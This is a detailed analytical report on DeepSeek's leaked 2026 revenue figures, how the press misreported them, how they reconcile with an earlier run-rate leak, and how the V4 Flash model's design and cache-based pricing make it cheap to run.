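# DeepSeek's tenfold revenue growth in 2026 and the part played by V4 Flash

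## How DeepSeek earns money

In August 2026, the US technology news site The Information reported in *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* that the Chinese AI company had taken in about 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million, between January and July, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. Outlets that repeated the story, including Turkey's DonanımHaber in *DeepSeek'in geliri bir yılda 10 katına çıktı* and China's 智东西 in *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), linked the growth to V4 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model in DeepSeek's V4 series. Whether V4 Flash drove the growth depends first on what DeepSeek charges for, because a widely used model can still bring in almost no revenue.

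### The company

DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou, China, that builds large language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Its founder and chief executive is Liang Wenfeng, and it grew out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which trades using mathematical models. According to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years, and High-Flyer paid for its research and computing.

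DeepSeek had no outside investors until a round in June 2026, which *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) describes as leaving Liang in control. Liang made the largest contribution, which a source quoted in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) put at around 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan. 动察Beating reports that he still held more than 75% of the company after a second round in October.

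With an owner like this, DeepSeek has not urgently needed customers. One of Jiang's sources recalled that Liang told investors at an online meeting in May 2026 that the company wanted to do only what would make its models more intelligent. DeepSeek may therefore have had little revenue before the tenfold increase. It is private and publishes no accounts, so outsiders know about its finances only from leaks.

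### What DeepSeek sells and what it gives away

DeepSeek sells access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive text back. Nearly all of its revenue comes from the API, according to The Information's September reporting, as relayed in 张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. The chatbot that made DeepSeek famous is free and carries no advertising, so it earns nothing.

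That chatbot had about 130 million monthly users in October 2026, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek前端代码出现“额度耗尽”提示，开发者猜测将首次推出C端付费方案* (2026), which doesn't give a source for the figure. 字母AI's *梁文锋“量化”聊天* (2026) reports that in May Liang described these users to investors as purely a cost, though one that might prove useful later, and admitted that DeepSeek had at one time not wanted to keep them. By mid-November the company was limiting their use. 陈's *DeepSeek给免费对话标了价，谁先赚到钱* (2026) lists a cap of about 40,000 characters per input, a daily quota, and a block on resuming long conversations after seven idle days.

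Later that month some users found a new button under each answer that showed a breakdown of what the exchange would have cost at API prices. Many took it as a first step towards a paid chatbot. When 凤凰网科技 tested the feature for *一轮对话消耗2分钱，DeepSeek开始“打表计费”了* (2026), the breakdown still carried the word "free", and DeepSeek had announced no plan to charge. Developers had also found quota-handling code in the chat website and linked it to a subscription called "Coding Plan", but IT之家 treats that as guesswork.

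Some heavy users would apparently rather pay. 字母AI reports that, because DeepSeek sells no membership, they top up an API account and continue their conversations in a demonstration chat page. DeepSeek (2026) published that page on 13 November, when it began selling web search, file reading and voice through the API, with tool fees on top of the charge for text. None of this can have contributed to the tenfold figure, which only covers revenue up to the end of July.

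Most of DeepSeek's well-known competitors also sell subscriptions. A ChatGPT or Claude subscriber pays a fixed sum each month for a larger allowance, which gives the seller fairly predictable income, as 陈 explains. Income from a metered API varies with how much each customer uses it. DeepSeek has no subscriptions, so its sales can't be estimated from a subscriber count. Its revenue is roughly the amount of text that customers pay to have processed, multiplied by the price, and use of the free chatbot doesn't add to it. Revenue can rise because customers send more text, because DeepSeek raises its prices, or because customers switch to a more expensive model.

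DeepSeek also earns nothing from much of the use of its models outside its own services. It releases them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. V4.1-Flash, which replaced V4 Flash in September 2026, is under the MIT License, which permits commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The licence requires no royalty, so other firms can sell the same models in competition with DeepSeek. DigitalOcean's *Release Note* (2026) lists both V4 Flash and V4 Pro, the larger model of the series, among the models that the American cloud company was serving to its customers by July. Those customers pay DigitalOcean, and DeepSeek receives none of the money unless the two companies have a private arrangement.

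The resold product may differ from the original. Microsoft has offered V4 Pro through its Azure AI Foundry, at one stage without the discount for repeated text that DeepSeek's own API applies by default. Customers who sent a lot of repeated text therefore had a reason to buy from DeepSeek directly.

### One request, from text to charge

DeepSeek charges by the token, which its *Models & Pricing* defines as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Each model has three prices per million tokens, for uncached input, cached input and output. Uncached input is text that the model must process from scratch. Cached input is text that it has processed recently and whose intermediate results DeepSeek has kept on disk. Output is the text that the model writes.

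Cached input exists because each API request has to include the earlier conversation. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* gives the example of a customer who asks for the capital of China and then for the capital of the United States. The second request contains the original instruction, the first question and the model's answer, followed by the new question. DeepSeek has just stored everything before the new question, so the customer pays the cached price for that part.

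The match must start at the beginning of the text and cover a whole stored block. If an analyst sends the same long financial report three times, each time followed by a different question, the analyst pays the full input price for the first two requests. The system detects the shared beginning and stores it separately only after the second request, so the report gets the cached price in the third. DeepSeek promises no particular hit rate and clears unused entries within hours or days. It returns a count of cached and uncached input tokens with each answer, so customers can check their bills.

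DeepSeek's free chatbot shows users a breakdown of what each chat costs. *DeepSeek Now Shows You What Each Chat Costs* (Faisal, 2026) itemises one turn of a long conversation from users' screenshots, at the off-peak rates of November 2026. 凤凰网科技 compared the chatbot's rates with the official price list for V4.1-Flash and found that they matched.

| Part of the turn | Tokens (approx.) | Yuan per million tokens | Charge in yuan |
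|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 185,000 | 0.02 | 0.0037 |
| Uncached input | 12,000 | 1 | 0.0120 |
| Output | 1,470 | 4 | 0.0058 |
| Total | 198,470 | | 0.0215 |

Cached text made up 94% of the input but only about 17% of the charge. The 12,000 fresh tokens cost more than everything else combined. If the whole input had been fresh, the turn would have cost about 0.20 yuan, more than nine times the actual charge.

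Nobody paid for this turn because it took place in the free chatbot. An API customer who sent the same text at the same hour would have paid 0.0215 yuan from a prepaid balance. DeepSeek multiplies tokens by price and deducts the result first from any free credit it has granted the customer, then from money the customer has added. The added money does not expire, according to DeepSeek's *FAQ*, but granted credit does.

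These rules make usage a slightly less exact guide to income. Tokens bought with granted credit count as usage like any others but bring in no cash. A top-up brings in cash before any usage, but under ordinary accounting rules it becomes revenue only as the customer spends it.

### Why agents mostly reread

A growing share of API use comes from agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools. An agent that writes software reads the files, edits them, runs the program, checks the result and tries again when something fails. APPSO's *DeepSeek 给大模型划出的「斩杀线」，斩的到底是什么* describes tasks that last for hours, call tools dozens of times, and can use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as before without producing much more code. In one example, somebody asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for a simple 3D game. It produced a single web page, using 690 million tokens at a cost of nearly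 3,000 yuan.

Most of those tokens are repeated. Each step an agent takes is a new request that includes the instructions, tool descriptions, files and a record of all earlier steps. In Franzen's example, an agent that makes 100 requests, each starting with the same 500,000 tokens, uses 50 million tokens of cached input, not counting new material.

The record also grows as the agent works. If the first request holds *S* tokens and each step adds *d* more, then *n* requests carry *nS* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens, and the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. For example, a hypothetical agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step (500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by tools) would send 3.45 million input tokens over 50 requests. About 97% of them would be text the model has already processed, which it could read from the cache if the cache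 never misses.

Rereading initially makes up a smaller share of the bill than of the text processed, because cached input is so cheap. At the rates in the table above, those 50 requests cost about 0.26 yuan, and cached input accounts for roughly a quarter of it. That share grows as the task gets longer. At 200 requests, the bill is about 1.59 yuan and cached input makes up 55% of it. DeepSeek (2026) likewise wrote in its launch notice for V4.1-Flash that cache-hit charges "often account for a large share of agent costs".

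Token counts, the usual evidence for a model's success, are a poor guide to V4 Flash's revenue when most of the tokens sell at a fiftieth of the normal input price. The price of cached input looks negligible on a price list, but it can determine much of what DeepSeek earns from its heaviest customers.

### Revenue, run rate, gross margin and net loss

Press reports on AI companies use four financial measures that are easy to confuse. An invented company, Lantern, illustrates the differences. Lantern sells API access to one model, and its monthly sales from January to July are 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 million yuan.

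Revenue is the total of sales in a stated past period. Lantern's revenue for the seven months is 70 million yuan.

A run rate is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Lantern's July sales times twelve give a run rate of 192 million yuan, although the company has never sold close to that much in a year. The measure is useful for a fast-growing business, but it assumes that sales will stay at the latest month's level, and it depends heavily on the month chosen. January's sales would have given 48 million. It is a mistake to compare a run rate with another year's revenue as if both were sales already made.

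Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. For Lantern, that cost is mainly the chips and electricity that run the model for customers. If it comes to 28 million yuan on revenue of 70 million, 42 million remains and the gross margin is 60%. Gross margin doesn't account for what Lantern spent on creating the model.

Net loss includes all costs and income. Suppose Lantern spent 80 million yuan on research and training its next model and 20 million on administration, and earned 8 million in interest. Its net loss would be 50 million yuan (42 − 80 − 20 + 8 = −50), despite the healthy margin. The net loss can also differ widely from the cash Lantern paid out. When Lantern buys servers that it expects to use for five years, its accountants spread the price over that period, so a very large purchase in July would barely affect the loss for the period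 ending that month.

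## Tracing the tenfold figure and putting it on one time basis

The tenfold figure compares seven months of revenue in 2026 with all twelve months of 2025. Some outlets misreported it as a comparison between equal periods. The figure comes from a single leak and is hard to reconcile with an earlier leak about DeepSeek's run rate.

### One leak and its retellings

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu published the tenfold figure in The Information shortly before midnight on 25 August 2026, California time, which was the afternoon of 26 August in China. They cited two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's financial data. 智东西 reported that the company had not answered a request for comment.

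The full article is for subscribers, so most readers will have seen its figures secondhand. 智东西 published the fullest retelling within two hours. *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, by 张 for the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), reports much the same information. The best account in English is *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, from The Standard in Hong Kong. Where these accounts give the same item, their numbers match, and the table combines them. All the table's figures are leaked except 2025 revenue, which is calculated as a tenth of the 2026 figure.

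| | January to July 2026 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 475 million yuan | about 47.5 million yuan (calculated) |
| Net loss | about 715 million yuan | 935 million yuan |
| Gross margin, whole company | 44.6% | not given |
| Gross margin, API only | 82.9% | not given |
| Spending on AI computing | about 11 billion yuan | about 1.2 billion yuan |

The accounts agree because they share a source, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The opening lines of The Information's article already give the loss of about 715 million yuan, so the fact that 张 credits the loss figures to Bloomberg does not establish that Bloomberg had its own information. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters appears to have confirmed the revenue figure independently.

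By September the origin of the numbers was harder to see. On 4 September, 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) took them from the Chinese magazine 财经 (Caijing), which had taken them from "recent media reports". 财经 had spoken to several people involved in DeepSeek's fundraising, but cited them for the company's valuation, not its revenue. A reader could easily have mistaken 财经 for a second source for the 475 million yuan. 凤凰网 also warned that revenue and computing spend are different measures, and that the gap between them is not DeepSeek's loss. A copy of the story on a finance portal, 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026), noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed the operating figures.

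The closest thing to an official document on DeepSeek's finances is a July 2026 stock-exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed Chinese company with a tiny indirect stake in DeepSeek. Korrun described the investment but withheld DeepSeek's assets, revenue and net profit as trade secrets, according to 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026). The filing did show that a fund in which Korrun's subsidiary had invested paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company. DeepSeek itself had never publicly announced or detailed that funding round, according to Reuters' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026).

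DeepSeek was raising its second funding round when the revenue figure leaked. Fan and Li (2026) reported on 25 July, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that the company had told prospective investors it was suspending the deal. 字母AI wrote that the round had reportedly resumed by 7 August at a valuation of 500 billion yuan. Osawa and Liu mentioned the round in the same sentence as the revenue. 智东西 reported that DeepSeek had also hired investment banks to prepare for a stock-market listing in 2027.

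The people who know a company's finances during a funding round may include investors and advisers who gain if it looks strong, which is a reason for caution about the leaked figures. But the same leak included a net loss larger than the revenue and an 11 billion yuan computing bill, which someone who only wanted to flatter DeepSeek might have left out. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the round came to about 100 billion yuan in October, against a target of 50 billion in August.

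### How seven months became a year

Osawa and Liu wrote in their opening sentence that the seven-month revenue was roughly ten times DeepSeek's "full-year 2025 revenue". The headline in The Information shortened this to a tenfold jump "from 2025". The Standard kept the short form in its text, so its readers could not tell which part of 2025 the comparison used. 智东西 kept the full-year comparison.

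张 also had it right in the body of the article, but the headline uses 同比, the standard Chinese term for a comparison with the same period a year earlier, for the tenfold growth. The headline therefore compares January to July 2026 with January to July 2025. The article went up at 16:13 Beijing time, less than an hour and a half after the original, and the finance portal 中财网 had reposted it, headline included, by 16:49. Both versions also give revenue as growing *by* ten times (增长10倍), while 智东西 puts it *at* ten times the old level. Read literally, growth by ten times would make the new figure eleven times the old one and put 2025 revenue at about 43 million yuan.

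Turkey's DonanımHaber reported that DeepSeek's revenue had risen tenfold "in just one year". This wording is even less precise, because it could mean growth from one full year to the next, although 2026 had four months left when the figure leaked.

The credit given to V4 Flash grew in a similar way. 智东西 wrote that the rise in revenue reflected a growing preference for DeepSeek's open models, and that developers worldwide liked the V4 series, especially V4 Flash, for its low cost and high performance. 张 has a very similar passage, so the point probably comes from the original article. Both describe V4 Flash as popular, but neither gives its share of sales. DonanımHaber presented that popularity as a cause, writing that DeepSeek's leap was partly due to V4 Flash.

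### Average monthly revenue

Dividing each total by its number of months puts the two periods on the same basis. DeepSeek earned about 47.5 ÷ 12 = 4.0 million yuan a month in 2025 and about 475 ÷ 7 = 68 million yuan a month from January to July 2026. Average monthly revenue therefore rose about seventeenfold, which matches the reported tenfold multiplied by 12/7.

This is approximate because the original gives the multiple as "roughly" tenfold. If the true multiple was between 9.5 and 10.5, revenue in 2025 was between 45 and 50 million yuan and the monthly average rose between sixteenfold and eighteenfold.

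The seventeenfold rise is still not a year-on-year figure. Calculating one would require DeepSeek's revenue for January to July 2025, which none of the retellings gives. But those seven months can't have brought in more than the whole of 2025, so if the leaked figures are right, the year-on-year increase was at least tenfold. The headlines that used 同比 ("year-on-year") therefore made a claim that nobody had reported and that, if anything, understates the growth.

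The increase was more than tenfold, but its exact size depends on when in 2025 DeepSeek earned its revenue. If it earned the revenue evenly over the year, it made about 28 million yuan in the first seven months, and the increase was seventeenfold. If it earned 80% of the year's revenue in those months, the increase was 12.5-fold, and if it earned only 30%, the increase was about 33-fold.

The limited evidence on how DeepSeek's sales changed during 2025 is mixed. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek to focus on research over revenue in contrast to Silicon Valley* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, sales jumped suddenly early in the year, and February's revenue covered the company's ongoing costs for the first time. This suggests a strong start to the year. But the private research firm Sacra estimates that DeepSeek's run rate was $12 million at the end of 2025. That is $1 million a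 month, compared with an average of about $0.6 million for the year, so sales would have been well above average at the end of the year too. Both could be true if sales dipped in between.

The 2025 base is very small for a company that was already world-famous. In March 2025 DeepSeek put its models' theoretical revenue at $562,027 a day, Baptista reported for Reuters, but said its actual revenue was "substantially lower", partly because its website and app were free. According to the leaked figures, DeepSeek earned about as much in an average month of 2025 as in one of those theoretical days. This is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that actual revenue was lower, but the gap is very wide. Because the base is so small, an extra 20 million yuan of revenue in 2025 would have made the increase sevenfold instead of tenfold.

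### The July run rate

On 14 July, six weeks before the August leak, Jing Yang, Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa reported in The Information that DeepSeek's annualized revenue, or run rate, had "recently" reached between $400 million and $500 million through API sales. They cited three people with knowledge of the matter and connected the growth with DeepSeek's plans for a second funding round and a listing in Shanghai.

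The headline of PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO* also drops the word "annualized" from this figure, although the article keeps it. In August it emerged that DeepSeek had taken in $70.7 million in seven months, which would have surprised anyone who had read only the headline.

A run rate of $400 million to $500 million a year means sales of about $33 million to $42 million a month. The seven-month total averages only $10 million a month, or about $121 million a year, less than a third of the lower end of the July range. Zhang wrote that the August figures confirmed the growth reported in July, but the two are compatible only if DeepSeek earned very little in the early months of the year.

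The table shows how little of the total remains after subtracting July's sales, assuming DeepSeek sold at the reported run rate for the whole month. It uses an exchange rate of 6.72 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by The Information's conversion of 475 million yuan into $70.7 million.

| Millions of yuan | July at a $400 million run rate | July at a $500 million run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in July | 224 | 280 |
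| Left for January to June | 251 | 195 |
| Average month, January to June | 42 | 33 |
| Left for January to May if June matched July | 27 | nothing: June and July alone exceed the total by 85 |

The figures are consistent if only July reached the reported run rate and January to June averaged 33 to 42 million yuan a month. But the run-rate report appeared on 14 July, when the last complete month was June. If June's sales were already at a $400 million run rate and July's were no lower, January to May brought in at most 27 million yuan. That is about 5 million a month, slightly more than the 2025 average and less than Sacra's estimate for the end of 2025. The upper part of the reported range can't have held for both June and July, because above a run rate of about $424 million, sales in those two months alone would exceed the seven-month total.

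Using the run rate of $400 million to $500 million gives multiples much larger than ten. It is 57 to 71 times DeepSeek's 2025 revenue of roughly $7 million, but that compares a run rate with a year's revenue. It is 33 to 42 times the $12 million run rate that Sacra estimated for the end of 2025. This second comparison uses run rates for both dates, though one figure was leaked and the other is an outside estimate.

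### What could close the gap

DeepSeek has explained neither figure, so any reconciliation is inference. Three explanations are plausible, and they could all be partly true.

Sales may have risen very steeply after April. DeepSeek released the first version of V4 Flash on 24 April, and CnTechPost's *DeepSeek reportedly seeks over $7 billion in funding, setting Chinese AI record* (2026) reports that in May the plan to raise money was pushing the company to earn revenue faster. The next table gives two invented sales paths that each total 475 million yuan and reach a $400 million run rate in July. In one, sales grow by 87% a month from January. In the other, they stay at 6 million yuan a month through April, jump in May, and then grow by about 60% a month.

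| Month of 2026 | Steady growth (millions of yuan) | Jump after April (millions of yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 6 |
| February | 10 | 6 |
| March | 18 | 6 |
| April | 34 | 6 |
| May | 64 | 87 |
| June | 120 | 140 |
| July | 224 | 224 |
| Total | 475 | 475 |

Both paths begin close to the 6.7 million yuan a month that Sacra's estimate for the end of 2025 implies, so a very steep rise is at least arithmetically plausible. The lower end of the July range fits better than the upper end. For steady growth to reach a $500 million run rate in July and still add up to 475 million yuan, January's sales would have to be about 1.4 million yuan, well below the 2025 monthly average.

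There is also some evidence of heavy use by June. DeepSeek's models accounted for nearly 23% of that month's tokens on Vercel's gateway, a service through which companies reach many different AI models, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek is preparing an IPO and chasing a $71bn valuation*. Only Anthropic had a larger share, at 32%. But this is only one gateway, and the shares are of tokens, not money. Sacra puts the run rate at $450 million in July. That is the exact midpoint of the leaked range, so the estimate may derive from the leak and may not be independent support for it.

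Even with a steep rise, June's sales in the two paths correspond to run rates of about $214 million and $250 million, far below what the three sources described in mid-July. The sources could have been right only if they were using sales data more recent than the total for June.

They may have had a few strong weeks in mind. A single week with sales of about 52 million yuan is enough for a run rate of $400 million. Two such weeks would account for about 103 million yuan of the seven-month total of 475 million, leaving some 370 million for the other 28 weeks, so they are compatible with that total. "Annualized revenue" can be calculated from a month, a week or a day, and the phrase alone doesn't show which was used. During a fundraising, a company and its backers also have a reason to prefer a strong recent period. At the valuation of 500 billion yuan that DeepSeek was seeking in August, investors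 would be paying about 610 times annual sales based on the seven-month total scaled up to a year, but only 150 to 190 times based on the July run rate.

The remaining explanation is prepayment, since a top-up is not revenue until the customer spends it. If the July figure was based on top-ups and the August figure on revenue, the July figure would be higher whenever balances were growing. Sacra calls the 475 million yuan "recognized" revenue, the accounting term for sales already delivered, but this may be its own label for the leaked figure.

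Prepayment probably can't account for most of the gap. Suppose customers topped up 224 million yuan in a month, enough for a $400 million run rate, but used only 120 million, the June figure on the steady path. Their unspent balances would grow by 104 million yuan that month. A wave of new customers might cause this once, but customers seem unlikely to keep paying for nearly twice as much as they use.

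Another possibility is that one of the leaks was wrong. But in September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* gave a new run rate and put the level of a few months earlier at less than $500 million, so The Information had not withdrawn the July figure.

Most likely, revenue rose very steeply in the spring and early summer, and somebody calculated the run rate from a short, favourable stretch near the end of that rise. Between 86% and 95% of the seven-month revenue would then have arrived in the last three months, based on the two paths above. V4 Flash went on sale only about a week before those three months and remained on sale throughout them. The timing is therefore consistent with the claim that V4 Flash drove the growth, but it is equally consistent with the rest of the V4 series driving it, since DeepSeek was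 also selling the more expensive V4 Pro before August.

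## What V4 Flash is and why it is cheap to run

V4 Flash and V4 Pro went on sale on the same day, share most of their design, and differ mainly in size. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Both accept up to one million tokens of text at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on the series, describes how both models reduce the cost of processing long texts. Much of this design is meant for agents, which resend the same text at every step.

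### Active and total parameters

V4 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a conventional language model uses all of them. It divides most of each layer into 256 blocks, called experts, and a routing step picks six of them for each token. An additional expert in each layer processes every token. Across its 43 layers, the model uses about 13 billion parameters per token.

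These active parameters determine how much computation V4 Flash needs. Each is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the model needs about 2 × 13 billion = 26 billion operations per token. If all 284 billion parameters were active, it would need 568 billion, almost 22 times as many. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and needs about 98 billion operations per token, nearly four times as many as V4 Flash.

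The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters. All 284 billion of V4 Flash's parameters must be ready for use, even though most are idle at any moment, because the next token may require any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, V4 Flash would occupy 284 gigabytes and V4 Pro 1,600 gigabytes.

A provider pays for that memory once per running copy of the model but pays for computing with every token. One copy can serve many customers at once, so the memory cost per customer is small on a busy service. Running V4 Flash for a single user takes just as much memory, but the cost isn't shared. The design therefore suits a company with heavy traffic.

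Splitting the model this way creates extra work because the experts sit on different chips, which must constantly exchange data. DeepSeek wrote software that sends data for one group of experts while another group is computing. In its tests, this software ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong conventional software in general serving. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

### Compressing past text and selecting from it

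The 26 billion operations don't include most of the work of attention, the step that relates each token to the text before it. Attention takes longer as the text grows. For every token, a model computes a key, which it uses to find the token later, and a value, which holds the token's content. To process a new token, the model compares it with the keys of the earlier tokens and combines their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better.

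The model stores keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them all for each new token. In an agent session of one million tokens, standard attention would keep a million entries in each layer and read all of them for every new token.

V4 Flash keeps far fewer entries. Its first two layers use only the latest 128 tokens, and the other 41 alternate between two kinds of attention.

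In Compressed Sparse Attention, the model merges the entries of every four tokens into one by taking a weighted average, with weights that depend on the text. Neighbouring groups overlap, so each merged entry draws on eight tokens, but the number of entries still falls to a quarter. A small component called the indexer then scores every merged entry for its relevance to the current token, and the full attention calculation uses only the 512 highest-scoring entries.

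Heavily Compressed Attention merges each block of 128 tokens into one entry. This makes the record of the whole text coarse but short enough to use every entry, without selecting among them. Both kinds of layer also use uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens, which tend to matter most for predicting the next word.

The table applies these settings to a text of one million tokens. The counts are calculated from the technical report.

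| Type of layer | Long-range entries kept | Entries used for one new token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention, for comparison | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Compressed Sparse Attention | 250,000 | 640 (512 selected and 128 recent) |
| Heavily Compressed Attention | about 7,800 | about 7,900 |
| First two layers | none | 128 |

The indexer still has to score all 250,000 merged entries, so the compute required still rises with context length. But each comparison takes little compute, because the indexer's keys are only a quarter as long as the main entries and it uses very low-precision numbers.

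This compression can lose information, and the indexer can miss a relevant passage. On MRCR, a test of finding particular passages in a very long text, the V4 Flash preview scored 78.7 at one million tokens, compared with 83.5 for V4 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Retrieval in the V4 series stayed stable up to about 128,000 tokens and weakened beyond that.

### The savings against V3.2

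DeepSeek estimates that, with a context of one million tokens, V4 Flash needs 10% of the computing per token and 7% of the KV cache that V3.2, DeepSeek's main model from December 2025, needs. It estimates that V4 Pro needs 27% of the computing and 10% of the cache. The summary at the start of the technical report gives only Pro's figures, which are easy to mistake for Flash's. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, an explanation of the design for developers, gives the figures for both models.

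V4 Flash needs about 37% of V4 Pro's computing per token but about 70% of its cache, so its advantage is largest when it processes new text or writes an answer. The two models' costs are probably closer for cached input, which mostly uses storage and data transfer.

All these percentages are for a text of a million tokens. When a customer sends a short question, attention is only a small part of the work, and compressing earlier tokens saves little. V4 Flash is still cheaper to run than V3.2 in that case because it has fewer active parameters.

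### Keeping the record between requests

The cache discount depends on DeepSeek keeping the KV cache on disk after a request finishes. If the repeated text ends partway through a compression block, the servers recompute the last few tokens of that text.

Suppose an agent uses 95 million cached input tokens, 5 million uncached input tokens and 1 million output tokens. By reusing its earlier work on the cached input, V4 Flash processes 6 million tokens instead of 101 million, about a seventeenth as many. At 26 billion operations per token, this cuts the total from about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations to 1.6 × 10¹⁷, not counting attention.

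In exchange, DeepSeek has to store the entries and move them quickly. DeepSeek says the main cache for its later V4.1-Flash model takes 890 bytes per token, roughly a quarter of V4 Flash's. V4 Flash's main cache therefore takes about 3,600 bytes per token, or 3.6 gigabytes for a million tokens. A disk can hold many caches of that size, but a busy service creates new ones all the time.

The uncompressed entries for recent tokens would have taken about eight times as much space as all the compressed entries if DeepSeek had saved them for every token. It instead saved them at only two places in each exchange, the end of the customer's prompt and the end of the answer, but they still filled nearly half of the disk cache.

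The alternative was to store none of them and recompute them when needed. Each layer's entries depend on the 128 tokens before them in the layer below, so rebuilding them exactly through all 43 layers requires processing 43 × 128 = 5,504 tokens. DeepSeek found this too expensive in production and bought enough disk space instead. Under typical workloads, both kinds of entry stayed available for more than 72 hours.

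### Low-precision weights and speculative decoding

V4 Flash also takes up less memory because DeepSeek stores its experts in FP4, a format that uses four bits per number. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so each group of 32 numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks their range. Rounding a finished model this coarsely could damage it, so DeepSeek applied the rounding during the later stages of training, when the model's weights could still adjust.

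The dimensions in the technical report imply that the routed experts hold about 277 billion of the 284 billion parameters. Those parameters take up about 139 gigabytes at half a byte each, and their scale factors add about 9 gigabytes. If the remaining 7 billion parameters use one byte each, the whole model needs about 155 gigabytes, compared with 568 gigabytes in the common 16-bit format.

This mainly saves memory and the time spent moving data, because current chips multiply four-bit numbers by eight-bit numbers no faster at peak than they multiply two eight-bit numbers. DeepSeek calculates that future chips could be a third more efficient at multiplying four-bit numbers by eight-bit ones.

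Speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A language model normally produces one token at a time, and for each one the chips must fetch the active parameters from memory, which can take longer than the calculation. With speculative decoding, a small extra module drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. Because the main model checks every token, the method doesn't lower the quality of the output.

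The preview had a module that drafted one extra token. V4-Flash-0731 has a newer module called DSpark, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, which reproduces DeepSeek's description of the model. The newer module is probably why NVIDIA lists V4-Flash-0731 at 304 billion parameters instead of 284 billion.

In V4.1-Flash, DSpark drafts five tokens at once and estimates how likely the main model is to accept each one. A scheduler then decides how much of the draft to check, taking into account how busy the servers are. Checking tokens that the model then rejects wastes computation, so long drafts are less worthwhile at busy times. The gain also depends on the text. One benchmark set-up in the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash guide for vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, assumes an average of 3.51 tokens per pass of the main model.

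Together these methods let DeepSeek charge a low price without losing money on each request, which fits the leaked API gross margin of 82.9%. But they give DeepSeek only a limited advantage over companies that resell its models, because the weights and much of the software are public. A reseller still needs enough traffic to keep the experts busy and enough storage to keep old text for days. In its September launch notice for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek offered help to anyone planning a deployment with 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster.

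### The preview and the July retraining

DeepSeek moved many existing customers to the V4 Flash preview automatically on its release day, 24 April. Its change log shows that two older API model names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, pointed to V4 Flash from that day until DeepSeek withdrew them on 24 July. Some of V4 Flash's early traffic was therefore existing business.

The V4 Flash preview was close to V4 Pro on some tests and well behind on others. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, Flash solved 79.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and Pro solved 80.6%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, Flash scored 34.1 and Pro scored 57.9. DeepSeek attributes this gap to Flash having fewer parameters. Flash also trailed on harder agent tasks, the kind of work that uses the most tokens.

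The official version, V4-Flash-0731, followed on 31 July. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) notes that it came slightly later than the mid-July target and without an official V4 Pro. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) adds that the update applied only to the API, so users of the free chatbot didn't get the new model.

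The model's size and structure stayed the same. DeepSeek had redone only the post-training, in which a model already trained on a huge body of text is trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Each token therefore needed about as much computing as before, although the number of tokens used on a task could change.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests models on agent tasks, which they complete through a computer's command line. By DeepSeek's figures, which FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reproduces, V4-Flash-0731 scored 82.7, up from 61.8 for the V4 Flash preview and well above the V4 Pro preview's 72.1.

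The independent testing company Artificial Analysis measured about 79 on the same test. Flash's score on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, rose from 40 to 50. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that independent tests put the retrained Flash ahead of the larger Pro, which was still a preview at the time.

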